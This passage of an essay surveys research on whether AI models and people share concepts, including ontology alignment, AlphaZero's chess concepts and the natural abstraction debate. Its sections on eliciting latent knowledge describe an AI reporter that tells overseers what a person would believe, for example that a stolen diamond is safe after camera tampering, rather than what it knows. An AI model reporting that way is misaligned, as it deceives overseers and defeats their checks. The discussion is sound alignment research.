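People's categories have an internal structure as well as boundaries. Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In experiments in the 1970s, people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared these judgements with the embeddings of more than 40 language models.

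The researchers tested whether the models' category boundaries matched people's by grouping each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (identical groupings). The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. The highest score mentioned, 0.60, came from BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, which equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. Word embeddings from a decade earlier did about as well as many recent models, so a learner seems able to find these broad categories just from which words occur together.

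The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most text-generating models.

However, distances between embeddings may not predict well how a model would answer a question. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on the model Qwen2-VL. The similarities implied by its odd-one-out choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while those calculated from its internal distances had a correlation of 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the two figures were almost the same (0.51 and 0.49). Shani and colleagues also couldn't test the strongest commercial models, because they needed access to the embeddings.

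Their third test was about compression, the balance between having few categories and keeping the members of each category alike. They scored a grouping C of the items X with

L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. A lower total is better. Shani and colleagues set β to 1.

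A hypothetical model places a robin at 0 on a line, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 4 and a bat at 5. The table compares two ways to group the animals.

| Grouping | Bits | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; bat | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and bat | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The second grouping scores better, although the first is the one that people use.

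In the experiment, clusters taken from the models always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people accept some inefficiency to keep richer concepts. But the clustering program chooses groups that keep distortion low in the model's own space. The human data contain no coordinates, so the human categories presumably had to be scored in that space too, which puts them at a disadvantage. Human categories may be inefficient only when measured in a model's embeddings, since colour vocabularies are close to optimal when measured against human colour perception.

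### Training image models on human judgements

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) found that image models were often good at fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but poor at the broadest ones. One standard model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, rather than near other animals, because of their similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

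The researchers adjusted a large image model to predict the human choices from THINGS, including how uncertain people were. They used this "teacher" to answer odd-one-out questions about ten million new sets of pictures, and trained several other models to give similar answers. To test these models, they collected three kinds of new human judgements. The table shows how often the models gave the most common human answer. Random guessing would match that answer 33% of the time.

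| The three pictures | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The trained models could score higher than people because a model that always gives the most popular answer agrees with the majority more often than a typical person does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had learned from both text and pictures, scored at most slightly higher than the best image models without this training. The training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. When the pictures came from very different categories, the trained models were less certain on questions that took people longer to answer, which had hardly been true before the training.

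This agreement results from deliberate coordination, like that between harmonised product catalogues. The effects on other tasks are more interesting. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the models one labelled example of each category and had them classify new pictures. Training on human judgements improved the results in 32 of 40 cases. It also helped when the new pictures came from different subgroups from those used in training, and with photographs chosen because machines tend to misclassify them.

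These gains suggest that the human hierarchy contains information useful well beyond the original questions. If a model represents a lizard as an animal, it can apply what it learns from a lizard to other animals. However, people also chose the categories in these tasks, so a model with more human categories would have an advantage even if another way of dividing up the pictures were just as good for other purposes. The researchers add that judgements vary between individuals and cultures, so their training may favour the categories of the people who took part.

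### Brain activity

Neuroscientists compare models with people more directly by recording brain activity while someone reads, listens or looks at pictures. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies. In 22 of them, researchers gave the same material to a model and fitted a linear formula to predict the brain's response from the model's activity.

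Larger models usually predicted brain activity better, but they also supply more numbers to the formula, which can improve a prediction whatever the numbers represent. When one team compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Another team found that training on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, gave nearly the best match that any amount of text could achieve. Accurate predictions show that a model contains information related to brain activity, but not that the model and the brain divide that information into the same concepts.

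### Chess concepts that people didn't have

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess using only the rules and games against itself. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could predict many human chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, from the activity of its network. Because AlphaZero had the same rules and aim as human players but did not learn from their games or writing, this is better evidence of convergence than most results from language models. However, a network can contain information about a concept without using it as people do.

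Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores several possible continuations. The researchers compared its preferred continuation with a worse one and searched for a direction v in the network's space such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activity along the worse one. A direction that satisfies this in many positions may represent an idea that guides AlphaZero's choices.

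The researchers then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether this version chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether it was easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

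In the final stage, four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Wentworth's version of the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this, since it allows for natural concepts that people have not yet needed. But the experiment was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other strong moves. The players may have improved because they had practised or become used to AlphaZero's style. They also learned from examples without a definition, so each could have formed a slightly different concept that happened to lead to the right moves.

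The first filter also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about concepts that people might never learn. The researchers had discarded every concept they couldn't teach to another version of AlphaZero, so the grandmasters saw only the ones that were easiest to pass on.

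## What does the record of ontology alignment predict for concepts shared by AI and humans?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero saw only a handful of its concepts, and the odd-one-out experiments recovered a few dozen dimensions. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in any large model, so nobody can count how many have a human counterpart. The record of human-made schemes gives some idea of what that count would be, if models differ from people for the same reasons that people differ from one another.

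### The argument by analogy

The argument has three premises:

1. When people build conceptual schemes separately for one domain, the schemes match only in part, and the mismatches follow a pattern.
2. The pattern has general causes, such as how sharply the things in the domain differ, what each builder needs the scheme for and how finely each builder divides things.
3. The same causes operate when one of the two schemes belongs to a trained model.

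If all three are true, human and model concepts should also match only in part, and the mismatches should fall in the same places.

Measurements directly support only the first premise. The second is an inference from the similar mismatches in product catalogues, disease classifications and names for birds, and the third is mostly an assumption. The conclusion and the five predictions below are also inferences, since ontology researchers collected their evidence for other reasons.

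| Prediction | Pattern among people | AI models so far |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with clear physical boundaries match best | Local names for birds matched species closely, while conference ontologies shared few classes | Mixed, leaning against |
| Many matches are partial or one-to-many | 90% of the relations between GPC and UNSPSC were partial overlaps | Borne out in examples, but not counted |
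| General and purpose-laden categories diverge | Nearly half of the correspondences between top-level ontologies caused contradictions | Borne out for social and emotional concepts, mixed for general ones |
| Agreement in words overstates agreement in concepts | In over a third of matches by name with ICD-11, SNOMED CT's definition did not fit the name | Mostly borne out |
| Correspondences that are right singly can fail together | Five of seven matching programs produced contradictory alignments | Untested |

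The evidence on physical boundaries fits the analogy poorly. Studdiford and colleagues found that language models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five language models rate 766 Mandarin words from spoken stories on ten qualities. They then tested how well each set of ratings explained how listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's. Both sets explained some of it, but they differed most on emotion, social content and animacy (whether something is alive).

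The boundary between living and lifeless things is one of the clearest physical boundaries, so the analogy predicts agreement about animacy, but the result was the opposite. However, the raters were judging what words suggest, and Thompson and colleagues found that human languages also differ in this, even for natural kinds. A fairer test would have models sort the things themselves, but the evidence there is no more encouraging, since the "animal" dimension in the image network VGG-16 included cages.

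That dimension is also a partial match, as is Gemini's insect dimension, which combined parts of two human dimensions. Liu and colleagues counted partial matches for product schemes, but nobody has done this for a model's features.

Image models were poor at the broadest distinctions, such as telling lizards from plants, but language models recovered broad groups such as furniture and birds fairly well. Those groups are far less general than "continuant", so the experiments are only a weak test of what happened with top-level ontologies.

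### What "justice" brings to mind

The best evidence about social and emotional concepts comes from a word-association task. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "theory", and asked for four properties or situations that each brought to mind. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: things people sense or do, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and mere verbal associations. The researchers then checked whether, for example, the nouns that led people to mention feelings also led the models to mention them.

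The correlation between a model and people, averaged over the four kinds of answer, never exceeded about 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, perhaps because their training data overlap.

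The human figure comes from comparing group averages, and individuals agree less. The nouns were also translated from a German study, which could have lowered the models' scores. But on a second list of 235 abstract words from a different study, the best models reached only 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words on a named quality. The best model then came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models scored higher. So a model can rate how emotional a word is almost as people do, yet not mention emotion when asked only to describe the word. A researcher who used only these ratings would greatly overestimate how alike the concepts are. Du and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and internal distances in one of two models.

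The nearest evidence of correct translations failing in combination is the "reversal curse", one of the weaknesses reviewed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model that learned during training that A is B may be unable to answer that B is A, although it can easily do so when the prompt supplies the facts. A model can therefore have a fact right and still fail to draw a simple consequence from it. This evidence concerns facts, though, and doesn't test whether human labels for a model's features contradict each other.

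A conclusion that needs several labels to be right can also be much less reliable than any single label. If a researcher has labelled ten features, and each label has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

### Where the analogy breaks

The designers of the conference ontologies did not discuss their work with one another, but a language model trains on enormous amounts of text written by the people whose concepts we want to compare with its own. Its concepts should therefore match theirs much better than two ontologies match each other.

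*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid world written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even after the researchers rotated the whole world. It failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction, so it was relying on relations between directions that it had already learned from text.

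Ramidi and Scharp explain such results by the way people write. Someone describing a hike will mention mountains and trails together because they encountered them together. Text therefore reflects patterns in the world, but only as people have experienced them.

Other differences between people and models make a match less likely. The record covers only designers with human senses and purposes. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that concepts of visible things, such as dogs and tables, will stay much the same as AI improves, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, for instance, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed.

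The essay also expects AI systems to invent concepts for particular tasks. Only someone who plays chess needs the concept of a pawn, and a system with tasks that no human has would need concepts that no human has needed. The computation required partly limits this, since nobody uses quantum mechanics to calculate the path of a cannonball, but that limit matters less as computing power grows.

Concepts in an ontology also have sharper boundaries than those in a model. In ekaw, a paper either belongs to Accepted_Paper or doesn't, while a model's feature can be slightly active. Two graded concepts can match to any degree, and models have no declarations that two features exclude each other, so mismatches may go undetected that a reasoning program would report as contradictions in ontologies. But human concepts are graded too, and some of the disagreement between ontologies may come from forcing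 those concepts into definitions.

These differences work in opposite directions, so figures such as 55% for anatomy or 22% for GPC and UNSPSC shouldn't be applied to AI models. The kinds of mismatch found between ontologies are a better guide to how AI and human concepts might differ.

### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has described AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth's best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that this accounts for most of their other disagreements.

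Suppose human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's terms, or only one so long that developers would need extreme precision to get it right. Developers then can't give the AI human values or rely on it to follow instructions, because instructions consist of human concepts. Interpretability gives them rough correlations that fail in new situations. An AI that cares about keeping "humans" around may have a category that also covers something that takes fewer resources to keep. Wentworth wrote that a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world, and gave Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%. If natural abstraction mostly works, all these approaches become possible.

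Yudkowsky's reply was more qualified than Wentworth's summary of his view. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about action, and the most in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" is one example. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no category for easiness, but several for how well different methods work on a problem. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, are also reflective, unlike apples and gluons.

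One commenter objected that human values are also facts about the world, so an AI that has to predict people would benefit from representing what they want, just as it represents what electrons do. This seems right for prediction, but the commenter added that the AI's own goals need not be connected to that representation.

The record of ontology alignment fits Yudkowsky's ordering fairly well. Agreement was good on birds and body parts, and poor where a category depended on what its users were doing, as with fractures in SNOMED CT and ICD-11. But those disagreements were among people, who usually understood one another's categories once somebody explained them, so the record doesn't show that concepts at the far end of the ordering are impossible to translate.

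Yudkowsky also said that more of the disagreement was probably about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI at any chosen goal, even one with a good translation. Wentworth answered that they probably agreed about that, because his hopes rest on other methods.

### Ontology identification

Finding a human concept in a model's own terms is called ontology identification. *Ontology identification* introduces the problem with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and treat carbon atoms as basic items in the AI's model of the world. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, an accurate new model has no basic carbon atoms, so nothing in it counts as diamond under the programmers' definition.

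A person would redefine carbon, which amounts to writing a complex correspondence between the old model and the new one:

old:Carbon_atom ≡ new:Nucleus ⊓ (= 6 hasPart.Proton)

According to the essay, nobody has a general formula for changes such as redefining a basic carbon atom as a nucleus with exactly six protons. An AI that could only explain things in terms of basic atoms would instead conclude that its experimental results were the output of a giant computer, built from atoms, that simulates nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer.

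Even the sensible redefinition involves a choice. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the old definition doesn't determine whether it counts as carbon. The choice matters more for "person". If we redefine persons by their brain regions and mental abilities, we also decide whether a chimpanzee is one, so we can settle a moral question that nobody had noticed by translating a concept.

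The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, sees the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty in getting AI systems to report what they know. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could learn to do this in two ways:

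- A direct translator finds the part of the AI's model that represents the diamond and reads off the answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

If a robber tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe. But people can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases the two answers are the same.

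Training might favour the translator for being simpler, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the AI's terms, while the simulator needs a copy of a person's whole model of the world. In ARC's counterexample, the AI's model describes the room as physical fields, so a definition of "person in the room" has to build up through atoms, molecules and solid bodies. As the AI's model gets more detailed, the translator gets longer while the simulator stays the same length, so eventually the simulator is simpler.

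ARC worries most about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may not even look like categories to us. It doesn't consider a simple difference in level of detail the most likely problem. Among human-made schemes, the closest parallel to these messy mismatches is GPC and UNSPSC, whose overlaps are mostly partial.

### Shared concepts without safety

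Even a perfect translation would not solve the problem of the human simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so nothing needs translating. Suppose an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers without mistakes. An AI that reports its own best guess gets full marks, and so does a human simulator, which predicts the engineer's verdict. Their answers differ only on later code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training rewards only behaviour and nothing else favours one capable system over another, it may produce either.

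Developers could try to avoid this result by inspecting the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but they would then need to know what its features mean, which is the same translation problem.

An AI can also have a concept without acting on it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that training on human text gives models concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on. He thinks this makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' aims, but doesn't guarantee it. He also argues that an AI can follow instructions safely without matching human concepts exactly, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though some images fool it that wouldn't fool a person. Still, he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

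The source of the agreement also matters. Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that are easy to confuse: that models share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that it represents the world accurately, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental level of reality. They defend only the first and reject the last. Their clearest example is the dragon. Dragons don't exist, but the English and Portuguese words for them have matching neighbours, such as "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons fit the same pattern.

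Ramidi and Scharp argue that shared structure matters for the symbol grounding problem, the old puzzle of how words in a machine could mean anything. In a well-known thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two islanders without ever seeing a coconut. They reply that an octopus with a camera could look for a mapping between its pictures and the islanders' words, and so work out what "coconut" refers to. Methods such as vec2vec make this more plausible, but they match text models with each other far more reliably than they match text with images.

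Critics of the convergence hypotheses also argue that whether models will keep sharing our concepts depends on why they share them now. If reality permits no other concepts, those of models should stay close to ours however the models develop. But if the agreement comes from learning from human text and photographs, it could disappear when developers change how they train models. A system that learned mainly from quantum simulations or its own experiments might settle on concepts with no everyday counterpart. Most of the measured agreement fits both explanations, so it is a reason to be confident of shared concepts only in models trained roughly as they are now.

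### The case of "harm"

Developers train models to avoid causing harm, so it matters what a model's concept of harm covers. Broken bones and poisoning have clear physical signs, so a model will probably agree with people about them. Damage to a reputation is harder to agree on, because it depends on what other people think and on what would have happened otherwise.

A researcher might find no single feature for harm inside the model. There could instead be separate features for violence, distress and requests that human raters had rejected. Labelling the violence feature "harm" would be misleading, because it would respond to a surgery textbook but not to a polite letter that tricks a pensioner out of their savings. Some combination of features might come closer, as in complex correspondences between ontologies, where a concept in one matches a combination of concepts in the other.

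People also define harm according to their purposes. An insurer wants to know what an injury will cost, while a doctor records the side effects even of a treatment worth having. Training gives a model something like a purpose too, because the model does well in training if it predicts what raters will reject. The category of things raters reject could match harm in every case the raters understood, but differ from it on plans too complicated for them to follow.

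Asking the model to define harm would reveal little of this, since it would probably give a good definition. Emotion and social content are also a large part of harm, and Hong and colleagues found some of the largest differences between models and people on these.

Finally, several reasonable statements about harm can fail together:

- A wound is a harm.
- A surgeon's incision is a wound.
- A surgeon's incision benefits the patient.
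- Nothing that benefits a patient is a harm.

Together, these statements imply that surgeons never make incisions. People avoid the contradiction because they mean injury in the first statement and harm on balance in the last. A monitoring program that used one label for both would either flag every operation or miss some real injuries.

### Experiments that could separate the world from shared text

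Ramidi and Scharp suggest building simulated worlds in which researchers control the underlying facts and can generate pictures, sounds and text from them. Researchers could then deliberately make the text misleading. Suppose the world contains mushrooms and birds, and the descriptions use one word for anything red and another for anything brown. One model trains on the pictures and another on the descriptions. If the text model still separates mushrooms from birds, because the descriptions mention that only some of the red things fly, it has learned the structure of the world despite the vocabulary. If it groups things only by colour, the vocabulary has determined its categories.

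Researchers could also train two small language models on the same real text, but replace "harm", "hurt", "damage" and similar words with neutral ones in the second model's copy. If the second model still groups injuries with frauds and insults, it formed the category without those words. It might have relied on descriptions of other human habits, such as apologising and suing, so this experiment could rule out shared vocabulary as the explanation, but not shared culture.

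Training a model only on automatic radar, ultrasound and infrared recordings of animals could rule out more explanations for a match with human concepts. Ordinary photographs record the light that human eyes can see, usually from the height of a human head, as Ramidi and Scharp note. If the model's groups matched the local bird names that Ernst Mayr recorded in New Guinea, neither shared text nor shared eyesight could explain the match, though people would still have chosen where to put the sensors. The method would not work for harm or consent, because a radar recording can't show that a letter is fraudulent or that a patient agreed to an operation. A model could learn those concepts only from evidence of how people treat one another.
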